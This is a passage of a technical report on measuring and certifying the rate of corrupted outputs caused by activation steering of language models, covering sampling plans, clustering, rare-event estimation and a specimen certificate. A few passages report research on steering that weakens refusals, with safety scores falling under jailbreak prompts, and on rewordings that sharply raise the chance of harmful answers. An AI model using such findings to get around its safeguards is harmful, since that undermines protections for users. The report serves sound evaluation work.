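where p₀ and p₁ are the defect rates of the unmodified and modified models. To separate 0.05% from 0.1%, the formula gives about 37,000 independent outputs per model. Detector errors raise the number further.

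| Detector | Outputs per model |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 37,000 |
| 80% sensitivity, with a second reading that removes every false flag | 46,000 |
| 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, with no second reading | 124,000 |

If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the false flags nearly cancel when the inspector subtracts one flag rate from the other. They still add noise, which is why the last row is so large. If the intervention changes the style of the text, the detector may raise more false flags on one model than on the other, which would bias the comparison no matter how many outputs it includes. Readers who check the flags should therefore not know which model wrote each output.

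Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The inspector counts the prompts on which only the modified model fails, meaning that its output is defective, and those on which only the unmodified model fails. Prompts on which both fail or neither fails do not affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, only the modified model fails on 12 and only the unmodified model fails on three. The estimated increase in the failure rate is (12 − 3)/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. If the intervention had no effect, each of these 15 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that at least 12 would come from the modified model would be 1.8%. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Mahmud used to compare real and planted bugs.

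Pairing helps only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. The 37,000 falls to about 25,000 if half of the unmodified model's defects recur on the same prompts in the modified model, and doesn't change if the defects are unrelated.

A very small test would rarely find a significant difference, so finding none does not show that the intervention is safe. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any increase in the defect rate is acceptably small. Before inspecting any outputs, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable increase. The intervention passes only if the 95% upper bound on the increase is below the margin, so it fails if there is too little evidence.

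For example, suppose independent samples of 10,000 outputs contain five defects from the unmodified model and eight from the modified one. The difference is not significant, and the estimated increase is 0.03 percentage points, with an upper bound of roughly 0.09. The intervention passes with a margin of 0.1 percentage points but fails with a margin of 0.05. If both models' true rate is 0.05%, the test needs roughly 25,000 to 33,000 outputs per model for an 80% chance of passing with the stricter margin, depending on how the bound is calculated. Halving the margin roughly quadruples that number.

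The margin should depend on how much harm users would accept, not on the size of the available sample. In a product that generates a million answers a day, a margin of 0.05 percentage points would allow 500 more corrupted answers a day. Ghafouri fixed an equivalence margin in advance, which is good practice, but it was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or five percentage points. That margin may suit a comparison of judges, but in the same product it would allow 50,000 more corrupted answers a day.

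### Tests for any change in the output

Other methods test whether two models write differently in any way, without defining a defect. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect outputs from both models on the same prompts. They count how often two outputs have the same token at the same position, both for pairs from the same model and for pairs from different models. If outputs match less often across models than within them, the models probably differ. They can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling outputs between the two models' sets.

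With about ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It could also detect fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on computer code detectably changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles. In tests of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 differed from the original.

Another test, from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), compares the probabilities that two services give for the first token of a response, so each request needs to generate only one token. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test, which checks where each response from the tested service would rank among about 100 responses from the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

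These tests are better at detecting a small change in every output than a large change in a few. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared the perplexity distributions of two sets of 22,000 texts. The test missed the difference when 1% of the texts in one set came from another model, but detected differences of 4 to 5 percentage points. A corruption rate of 0.1% is a tenth of the rate it missed. *API-TAIL* adapted two general tests to allow for legitimate differences in settings and found that neither had any power to detect a substitute model answering 10% of 200 requests. Its own count of unusual responses had 33% to 100% power against the main substitutes at the same rate. This is further evidence for counting extreme outputs instead of comparing whole distributions when the fault is rare.

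A detected change also may not be damage. With enough text, a sensitive test should always detect steering. Temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions also change the output, often harmlessly. A significant result is more informative when the output should have stayed the same. For example, if an intervention should affect only medical questions, a developer can test for any change in answers about cooking and then have readers check the changed answers for defects.

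## Which outputs should be inspected when corruption is clustered?

Inspectors should usually read one output from each of many different prompts, covering every language, task and output length that matters to users. The earlier sample sizes are based on the assumption that defects occur independently across outputs. If most defects come from a few prompts, inspectors learn much less from ten outputs of one prompt than from one output of each of ten prompts. A targeted search can find vulnerable prompts faster, but the share of defective outputs in that search does not measure the defect rate in normal use.

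### Why corruption gathers in some prompts

Corruption can cluster in prompts that a steering direction fits poorly, in long outputs, and in sessions where one corrupted response leads to another. An edit to features used mainly for Hindi may damage only Hindi text. Server faults can also cluster by session. When Anthropic's system misrouted a request, the user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

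There is good evidence that the chance of a rare fault varies enormously between prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when it answered each question 10,000 times, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. Another model then reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each. For one question, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A fault can therefore be almost absent for one prompt and common for a close paraphrase, though the figures themselves do not carry over to corruption, because these models were unmodified and the fault was harmful content.

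### How much a repeated output adds

Suppose an inspector collects m outputs from each prompt and records a defective output as 1 and a sound one as 0. Let v be the variance of one such record. If the m outputs were independent, their total would have variance mv. If any two outputs from the same prompt have correlation r, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rv, and the variance becomes mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

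design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would estimate the defect rate equally well. When r is 0, repeated outputs are as good as new prompts. When r is 1, all outputs from a prompt are alike and only the first is useful. For defects,

r = (c − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the overall defect rate and c is the chance that a second output from the same prompt is defective when the first one is.

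Suppose that one prompt in 200 is vulnerable, that half the outputs from a vulnerable prompt are defective, and that other prompts never fail. The overall defect rate p is then 0.25%, c is 50%, and r is just under 0.5. With ten outputs per prompt, the design effect is about 5.5, so 600 outputs estimate the defect rate only about as precisely as 109 independent outputs would.

| Outputs per prompt | Chance that 600 outputs miss the problem | Prompts needed for a 5% chance of missing it | Total outputs needed |
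|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1,197 | 1,197 |
| 2 | 32% | 798 | 1,596 |
| 5 | 56% | 617 | 3,085 |
| 10 | 74% | 599 | 5,990 |

Even with unlimited outputs per prompt, an audit would need 598 prompts, because the sample has to include a vulnerable one. Two outputs per prompt may still be sensible when prompts are hard to create, such as coding tasks that someone has to build. Repeats also lose little information when clustering is weak. Ten outputs per prompt have a design effect of only 1.09 when r is 0.01.

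Ignoring the clustering makes the upper bound on the defect rate too low after a clean inspection. An inspector who found no defects in the last row's 5,990 outputs and treated them as independent would report an upper bound of 0.05%. But a model with a defect rate of 0.25% has a 5% chance of producing that result, so the bound is five times too low. A safe alternative is to count prompts, treating a prompt as defective if any of its outputs is defective. With 599 clean prompts the bound is 0.5%, which is cautious but holds for any r.

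### Sessions and shared causes

A session is also a cluster, and testing its steps separately can be misleading. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents that might complete a dangerous task. In its example, a published four-step test, the agent failed all ten tries at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those forty results support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, or within 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

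Corruption in one response can affect the next if the product keeps the context between requests, but not if each request starts with an empty context. A developer might test the tenth response in a conversation by writing nine clean exchanges for the model to continue, but in real use some of those nine may already be corrupted. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own method, which assumes that the agent is no more likely to fail from prepared test states than from states it reaches by itself. The test cannot check this assumption.

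A shared cause also invalidates the calculation. If two steps each succeed 1% of the time, both succeed 0.01% of the time when they are independent, but 1% of the time when one hidden condition decides both. For corruption, the hidden condition could be a faulty server or a feature of the user's first message. The simplest protection is to sample whole sessions and count each session once.

### What food inspectors have found

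Food inspectors have studied clustered contamination for longer. Animal droppings may contaminate a small patch of a field, while dirty irrigation water may contaminate all of it. *A Validated Preharvest Sampling Simulation* (Quintanilla Portillo, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) modelled a one-acre field of leafy greens with one contaminated circle covering 0.3% of its area. The typical chance of accepting the field was about 85% with 60 samples from random places, the usual number in the industry, and about 5% with 1,200 samples.

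The zero-defect formula assumes independence, but it gives almost the same figures, 85% and 4%, even though the contamination is clustered. This is because the places were chosen at random, so each sample had the same chance of landing in the circle wherever the others fell. Clustering by prompt likewise does not weaken a sample that takes one output from each randomly chosen prompt.

Placement made a clear difference. With one contaminated circle, random sampling accepted the field about 90% of the time, and with six circles about 63%. Dividing the field into blocks and sampling at random within each gave similar results. Evenly spaced samples, as a worker might collect while walking up and down the rows, accepted it nearly 100% and 75% of the time, and their performance varied much more with where the contamination lay. (The text says this comparison used 60 samples, but the list of settings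 says 30, which fits the results better.)

Quintanilla Portillo and colleagues also tested the model against field trials with marked bacteria. In the two trials with a contaminated patch, they recovered the bacteria from 3 and 7 of 228 samples, and the model had predicted between 1 and 19. The check was much weaker for contamination scattered thinly across the field, because the model predicted anywhere from 0 to 228 positive samples.

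In a simulation of bins of corn contaminated with aflatoxin, a mould toxin, evenly spaced probes detected highly clustered contamination less often and less consistently than random ones, and 100 probes did far better than five or ten. In studies of powdered infant formula, however, evenly spaced samples were at least as good as random ones and up to 37% more powerful. The results probably differ because the contamination was distributed differently. In the formula studies, a fault contaminated everything that came off the line for a few minutes, and samples taken at regular intervals cannot all miss a contaminated run longer than the interval. For language models, regular sampling over time may therefore be better for detecting a server fault that lasts for hours, and random sampling for finding prompts that are vulnerable to corruption.

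When contamination was spread over the whole field, it hardly mattered where the samples were taken. The chance of accepting the field fell from about 85% to 30% as the total weight of the samples rose from 150 to 1,200 grams. For a model that corrupts tokens evenly across all its outputs, the equivalent of sample weight is the total amount of text inspected.

### When a plan assumes even contamination

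A sampling plan that assumes the wrong pattern can give misleading results, as with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections in newborns. Its cells tend to occur in clusters of varying size in infant formula, but international risk assessments assumed they were spread evenly, according to the review *Cronobacter Species in the Built Food Production Environment* (Ebrahimzadeh Mousavi, Hunt and colleagues, 2023). The review warns that this assumption leads people to misread both positive and negative samples, and to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

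As a simplified example, suppose formula contains an average of one cell per 100 grams. If the cells are scattered independently, a 300-gram sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If they come in tight clumps of 30 at the same average, there is only one clump per 3,000 grams, and the chance falls to about 10%. Fewer bottles would be contaminated, but each contaminated bottle would contain many more cells. Similarly, when broken tokens come in bursts, an inspection plan based on their average rate overestimates the chance of finding any.

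The stage at which inspectors sample also matters. *Leafy Green Farm-to-Customer Process Model Predicts Product Testing Is Most Effective* (Reyes, Quintanilla Portillo and Stasiewicz, 2023) simulated contamination spread over a whole field, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it, followed by washing and other treatment. Tight clusters were harder to detect in the early stages. After effective treatment, sampling detected almost nothing, because so few bacteria remained. If a product filters its outputs, developers should likewise inspect them before the filter to learn what the intervention does. Inspecting them after the filter shows what users receive.

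The comparison between fields and prompts has limits. Nearby places in a field tend to share contamination, but prompts have no comparable map, and a paraphrase can behave quite differently from the original. The contaminated share of a field is also roughly the share of the crop affected, whereas the share of prompts that are corrupted can differ greatly from the share of use affected, because one prompt may be a thousand times as common as another and the mix changes after release. Finally, a laboratory can combine 60 samples and grow any bacteria in them before testing, but combining 60 answers for a judge model would only make a small defect harder to find.

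### Sampling each kind of prompt

Stratified sampling divides prompts into groups, or strata, and samples at random within each. The strata might be combinations of language, task and expected output length. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of real use and has an observed defect rate pₕ, then

overall defect rate = sum of Wₕ × pₕ

A sample that mirrors real use can leave small strata almost untested. For example, if 1% of a product's users write in Tamil, a sample of 3,000 outputs would contain about 30 in Tamil. Finding no defects in those 30 only shows that the defect rate in Tamil is below about 10%. Inspecting at least 299 outputs per stratum lowers this bound to 1%.

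When some strata are oversampled, the overall defect rate has to be calculated with weights. Suppose an inspector reads 2,700 outputs in other languages and finds no defects, then reads 300 in Tamil and finds six. The estimated defect rate is 2% for Tamil and 0.02% overall. Without weights, the overall estimate would be 0.2%, ten times too high. The developer should report both the Tamil rate and the weighted overall rate, because the overall rate alone doesn't show how often Tamil users receive defective outputs. If the developer wants to claim that every stratum meets a limit, the plan also needs the correction for multiple claims described earlier.

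Strata help only if they separate prompts prone to corruption from the rest. Language and length are obvious variables to stratify by. A researcher could also use Gao and colleagues' measure of how well a steering direction fits each prompt, and place the worst-fitting prompts in their own stratum. This seems worth testing, but a poor fit may not predict corruption in other models.

Sometimes a developer can rule out part of the input. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, do this for ordinary software by proving that a program behaves correctly on some inputs and sampling only from the rest. If the remaining inputs make up a share w of real use, the number of tests needed to meet a given limit is multiplied by w. In one example, the remaining inputs made up 0.57% of use, so each test on them replaced about 176 ordinary ones.

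Nobody can prove that a language model's text is sound in this way. But if a program steers only 5% of requests, the unmodified model answers the other 95%, so steering adds no corruption to those answers. To show that steering adds defects to at most 0.1% of all requests, the developer only needs to show that at most 2% of the steered outputs are defective. This requires inspecting 149 outputs instead of 2,995.

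### Stress tests at higher steering strength

Raising the steering strength is an easy way to find defects, but it does not show how often they occur at the intended strength. Ray and Thakkar point out more generally that a failing input proves only that failure is possible.

A stress test can still contribute to an estimate if it starts from a random sample of real prompts. Suppose an inspector runs 10,000 such prompts at 1.5 times the intended strength and 200 of them give corrupted outputs. The inspector then reruns those 200 prompts once each at the intended strength, and 20 of the new outputs are defective. These prompts represent 2% of use and fail 10% of the time, so they account for defects in about 0.2% of all outputs.

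The other 98% of prompts still need to be sampled at the intended strength. Even if 2,995 outputs from them contain no defects, these prompts could add up to about 0.1 percentage points to the overall defect rate. The stress test located the main problem but did not reduce the number of outputs needed to check the remaining prompts. If the inspector had written the 200 prompts by hand or found them by trial and error, their share of real use would be unknown, and the inspector could not estimate an overall rate from the 20 defects.

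### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects mathematically for having made defects more common. The inspector draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, which produces more of them. Each defective output then counts according to how likely it is under the model being tested:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of outputs, h(xᵢ) is 1 if output xᵢ is defective and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is its probability under the tested model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs from the proposal are defective, and each defective output is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. For a steered model, the same model with stronger steering would be a natural proposal.

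Angell and colleagues used activation steering in this way to estimate how often unmodified models give harmful answers. They adjusted the steering strength, mixed in some of the tested model's own predictions, and switched to the tested model after the first part of each answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 outputs. However, the main comparison left out questions for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about much rarer events.

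Pushing the proposal harder toward defects produces more of them but makes the weights less stable. An output's weight, p/q, is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under one model than the other, the whole output is about 145 times more likely. A few outputs can then dominate the estimate. The estimate can also be too low but look stable if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of defect, because a typical run will contain none of them.

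In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address both problems by training a proposal. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more common, and when the importance weights become unstable, they limit how far the proposal departs from the original model. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included in the comparison.

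That task resembles a search for stray characters, so the result is encouraging, but the estimates were rough. With 128 samples each from GPT-2, the average error at the 95th percentile was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to decide whether a model with a rate near 0.05% meets a limit of 0.1%.

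Another method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), changes existing completions step by step to reach unusual ones. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If s is a score that rises as an output approaches the event, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing levels of that score, then

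P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1))

A one-in-a-million event can be divided into six levels, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. The program keeps the cases that reach one level, varies copies of them, and counts how many copies reach the next.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the activations of models with one, two and four layers. It estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the most likely one, for probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The reference values came from more than four billion random inputs per distribution. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as zero. Splitting avoided most of these failures, but its estimates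 varied more from token to token than those of another method, which tended to overestimate. The better choice between these two methods depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. For a safety certificate, it may be the method that overestimates.

Their method can be biased because it varies activations according to a fitted approximation of their real distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating all text with the original model. The program pauses at intervals, groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and copies or removes outputs to balance the groups. Each output has a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that copying or removing outputs doesn't change a group's total.

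Suppose 100 partial outputs start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look suspicious. The program might continue with 50 copies drawn from those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the suspicious copies and none of the others end up defective, the estimated defect rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the outputs. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. They also report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on several safety tasks. An inspector can also change the definition of the event and reuse the same outputs, which would help if a defect sheet needed a late correction. The method should suit repetition loops, because they build up gradually. Splitting might not help much with malformed words, which can appear without any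 warning in the text before them.

### Adding up token probabilities

For a single prompt, a program can also calculate part of the defect rate exactly. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible continuations and add up the probabilities of the faulty ones they find. The total includes only those faults, so it can never exceed the true rate. In one test at temperature 0.8, this gave a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million after the model had generated 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 4.9%, so the true rate could still be almost anywhere between 6 in 10 million and 4.9%.

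The method works only for faults that later text cannot undo, such as a malformed word. It does not work for truncation, because a sentence that seems to stop early may continue.

A simpler calculation would work for wrong-script characters on many prompts. At each position in an ordinary output, the program adds up the probabilities of all wrong-script tokens, stopping after the first one that appears. The average total per output is an unbiased estimate of the share of outputs with such a token. For example, if the probability is one in 5 million at each of 500 positions, the share is 0.01%. Counting such tokens in 1,000 outputs would find none about 90% of the time, but the summed probabilities would give the rate directly. If the risk came from a few vulnerable prompts, though, the sample would still have to include some of them.

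Most of the methods above have the same limitation, because they estimate the defect rate for one prompt at a time, whereas the defect rate in use is the average over all the prompts that users send. In the earlier illustration, the inspector would still need 598 prompts even if they knew every sampled prompt's defect rate exactly.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory estimates how often a quantity exceeds levels that are rare or absent in the sample. Suppose the highest surprisal exceeds 14 nats in 1% of outputs and 16 nats in 0.1%. If the pattern continues, it will exceed 18 nats in 0.01%. This extrapolation works only if defects are in the tail of the same distribution as ordinary text. If they come from a separate mechanism, such as a sudden collapse on a few prompts, the scores of sound outputs contain little information about how common the defects are.

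Angell and colleagues extrapolated across prompts instead, building on a method by Jones and colleagues from 2025. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose defect rate is at most t, then

chance that at least one of n new prompts has a rate above t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 has a defect rate above 10%, the chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one such prompt is 63%. This probability is useful when corruption is clustered because it measures the risk of a severe failure on some prompt, rather than the average defect rate across all prompts.

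Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, randomly assigning 30% to an evaluation set and treating the rest as unseen. The forecasts were accurate, but nearly every unseen question had a paraphrase in the evaluation set. A developer who forecasts corruption should hold out whole topics or languages, because new users' prompts will differ from the test set in more than wording.

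## What can a certificate of side effects state?

A certificate can give an upper bound on the share of defective outputs for one exact intervention, one population of prompts and one written definition of a defect. If any of these changes, the bound may no longer hold.

### A specimen certificate

This illustration has invented results. It continues the case of the company that steers a help assistant to answer in Hindi by default.

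| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | 8-billion-parameter model, release 3.2, 16-bit weights, with checksums for the weights and the serving software |
| Direction | Mean activation on 500 Hindi prompts minus the mean on 500 matching English prompts, scaled to length 1, with a checksum |
| Layer and positions | Residual stream after layer 16, all output tokens |
| Strength | 4, where the average activation at this layer has length 40 |
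| Decoding | Temperature 1, no cutoff for unlikely tokens, limit of 1,000 tokens |
| Prompt population | First messages to the assistant in September 2026, one per user: 70% Hindi, 29% English, 1% Tamil |
| Defect sheet | Version 1.2; the unit is one response |
| Detector | Character, repetition and code rules plus a judge model; two readers check every flag |
| Detector errors | Detector and readers together found 240 of 300 planted defects (80%, or at least 75% with 97.5% confidence) |
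| Sampling plan | 4,920 random prompts, one response each, no confirmed defects allowed |
| Selection | Strength picked from ten in a separate pilot; first test of this strength |
| Result | Six flags, no confirmed defects |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of responses under these conditions are defective |
| Outside the claim | Later turns of a conversation, factual errors, style, refusals, and any comparison with the unmodified model |

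The checksums let a reader confirm that the company still runs the files it tested. The certificate should include one for the serving software too, because the faults in Claude's output came from that software and not from the weights. It should also list the strength with the lengths of the direction and of an average activation. If an average activation has length 40, a strength of 4 changes it by a tenth of its length when the direction has length 1, but by its full length when the direction has length 10.

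The sample is larger than the basic plan's 2,995 outputs because the detector and readers miss some defects. Its size comes from the earlier calculation, which uses the lower sensitivity figure of 75% and reserves half of the 5% risk for the chance that the true sensitivity is below that.

The 75% sensitivity depends on the mix of planted defects. Suppose the company planted 60 defects of each of five kinds, and the inspection found only 36 of the 60 with broken syntax. If every real defect were of that kind, the same clean result would only support a bound of 0.16%. A careful company would list the sensitivity for each kind of defect on the certificate.

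The plan is also strict on the developer. With a true defect rate of 0.01%, this intervention had about a 67% chance of passing.

### How the claim differs from "no loss of fluency"

"No loss of fluency" usually means that an average did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Suppose a judge rates 200 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fall in the mean has to be about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level. If each corrupted answer loses three points, a model that corrupts 2.7% of its answers would pass this test about half the time, even though its corruption rate is 27 times the limit in the specimen.

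The certificate also covers only the defects that the defect sheet counts. If the sheet excludes stilted or repetitive style, that style could spread through every answer without making the certificate false. A mean rating would probably reveal it, so developers should report the mean rating alongside the certificate.

### What voids a certificate

A certificate doesn't cover a new strength, because small changes in strength can have large effects. In the earlier illustration, doubling the strength raised the probability of a wrong-script token from 1.5% to 69%. A lower strength is probably safer, but without a new test we can't claim that with 95% confidence. A new layer or a new choice of tokens also requires a new test. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the strength at which most outputs broke down ranged from 3 to 80, depending mainly on which tokens they steered. Two certified directions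 used together also need a new test, because the combination is a new intervention.

A new model version has different activations, so adding the same vector to them may have a different effect. Changing the temperature changes how often the program samples unlikely tokens.

New languages and prompt populations are different, because a developer can sometimes keep a weaker bound. Suppose group h made up a share Wₕ of the certified population and now makes up W′ₕ, and that its defect rate pₕ has stayed the same. Then

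new defect rate = sum of W′ₕ × pₕ ≤ (largest value of W′ₕ/Wₕ) × old defect rate

If Tamil messages rise from 1% to 5% of the total while the other shares shrink, the largest ratio of new to old share is 5, and the bound weakens from 0.1% to 0.5%. The weaker bound allows for the worst case, in which all the defects were in Tamil. If a language was absent from the original population, its ratio is infinite and the certificate supports no bound. The formula also fails if the prompts within a group change, for example if Tamil users start asking for code.

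### Choosing among several settings

A certificate should list every setting the developer tried. In the earlier example, ten settings at the limiting quality had a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. If the developer reported only the setting that passed, readers couldn't tell how likely such a pass was by luck alone.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this but requires 5,296 outputs per setting instead of 2,995. The alternative is to choose a setting on a pilot sample and test it on a fresh one. Any luck that helped the setting get chosen doesn't carry over to the fresh sample, so 2,995 outputs are enough, not counting those from the pilot.

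| Method, for ten settings | Outputs to inspect | Settings it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 52,960 | All that pass |
| Pilot of 500 outputs each, then a fresh sample | 7,995 | One |
| Fixed sequence (explained below) | 29,950 at most | All before the first failure |

These figures assume a perfect detector. The pilot uses few samples, so it can miss low defect rates. A sample of 500 almost always contains a defect if the setting's defect rate is 1%, but it contains none 61% of the time if the rate is 0.1%. If the chosen setting then fails on the fresh sample and the developer tests the runner-up, they get a second chance to pass by luck, so the correction has to cover both tests.

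### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) give a general method for choosing settings with a guarantee on the error rate. They developed it for tasks such as outlining tumours in images, where the setting is a threshold applied to a trained model's output. The mathematics does not depend on how the model works, so the setting can also be a steering strength.

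The developer first fixes a limit α on the defect rate, an error level δ and a list of settings. For each setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that the defect rate exceeds α and calculates a p-value. For counts of defective outputs, this can be the probability of finding at most the observed number of defects if the defect rate were exactly α. The binomial formula given earlier for a plan's probability of acceptance gives this value when the defect rate is set to α and the acceptance number to the observed number of defects. The developer then applies a correction for multiple tests and keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting kept has a defect rate of at most α. If no setting passes, the list is empty.

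Because the guarantee covers the whole list, the developer may choose from it in any way, including by looking at the same data again. A company could certify four strengths and then use the one that most reliably produces Hindi. Without the guarantee, reusing the data this way would be another form of selection.

The choice of p-value matters a lot for rare defects. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) restates the method with a simple p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality:

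p = exp(−2n(α − observed rate)²)

when the observed rate is below α, and 1 otherwise. With α at 0.1% and no defects, this needs about 1.5 million outputs to reach 0.05, against 2,995 for the binomial formula. Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, and it ignores the fact that rare defects vary little from sample to sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a tighter bound, which for zero defects reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, the same as the binomial formula.

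They also describe fixed sequence testing, a correction that suits a series of steering strengths. The developer orders the settings before seeing the data, usually from most to least promising, and tests each at the full 5% level, without dividing the risk among them. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer certifies every setting before it. To certify any bad setting, the procedure would have to pass the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Later mistakes don't add to this chance, because they can occur only after the first bad setting has passed.

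For steering, the natural order is to test settings from weakest to strongest. The guarantee holds even if corruption does not rise steadily with strength, but a poor order makes an early failure more likely. The tests can use the same prompts for every setting because the p-values need not be independent.

The method can fail to certify a good setting, because a setting can be certified only after all the earlier ones pass. If five strengths each have a true defect rate of 0.01% and their results are independent, all five pass only 22% of the time under the zero-defect plan. Under the plan that allows two defective outputs in 6,294, all five pass 88% of the time.

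To test both signs, a developer can start two sequences at zero, one going up and one going down, and give each half the risk. The zero-defect sample then rises to 3,688 per setting. The method can also test several limits at once, such as at most 0.1% defective responses and at most 5% in the wrong language. Each setting gets a p-value for each limit, and the larger of the two has to be small enough.

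Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images and medical tables, not on steered language models. The guarantee assumes that the sampled prompts are drawn independently from the population on which the developer will use the setting, and that the loss is measured correctly. To allow for missed defects, the developer can multiply α by a lower bound on the detector's sensitivity, as in the specimen, and reserve part of the risk for that bound.

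### What steering evaluations measure

Recent evaluations of steering have widened the search for side effects, but mostly towards changes in behaviour.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 17 datasets, covering areas such as bias, hallucination, flattery and moral judgement. They steered one area at a time and measured the rest. Their summary of side effects, called entanglement, is

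entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, which improves on a plain average. But if one of 16 datasets falls by four points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is only one point, so the individual scores matter more than the summary. Siu and colleagues do give those scores, with significance tests. Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2%, while some social behaviours degraded by as much as 76%.

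Several of the datasets use multiple-choice questions, and the scoring program searches the response for the right answer. A response that contained the answer followed by a page of repeated symbols would count as correct.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. They distinguish three things the steering should preserve: general abilities, including fluency; closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests; and that same behaviour under attack. For Llama-8B with one common method, perplexity, which measures fluency, rose by only 0.04 from a baseline of 3.84. The safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, and from 0.55 to 0.27 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The fluency score therefore barely reflected the loss of safety, which was largest on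 jailbreak prompts.

They also reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Five checked text coherence, three checked benchmark performance, and four checked neither. Only two examined closely related behaviour, and neither did so under attack.

Other researchers try to avoid side effects by steering only when necessary. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate h that estimates, for each token, how much the activation resembles unwanted content:

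new activation = (1 − h) × old activation + h × steered activation

The model runs almost as normal when h is near 0, and the steering has its full effect when h is near 1. In Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate cut it to 9.8% with slightly lower perplexity.

To compare methods, they chose for each one the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Applying the same limits to every method is fair, but the limits apply to observed averages. They measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, on which the gate should stay nearly closed. Any broken text would be most likely on prompts that open the gate, which this check hardly covers.

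One of their printed examples suggests this matters. They steered a model away from bananas and gave it a sentence about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day. With the gate, one continuation avoided bananas but had the monkey living in a text file, while the continuation of an unrelated fairy tale was fine. One example can't show how often this happens, but a certificate for gated steering should sample prompts that open the gate and include the gate when it describes the steering strength.

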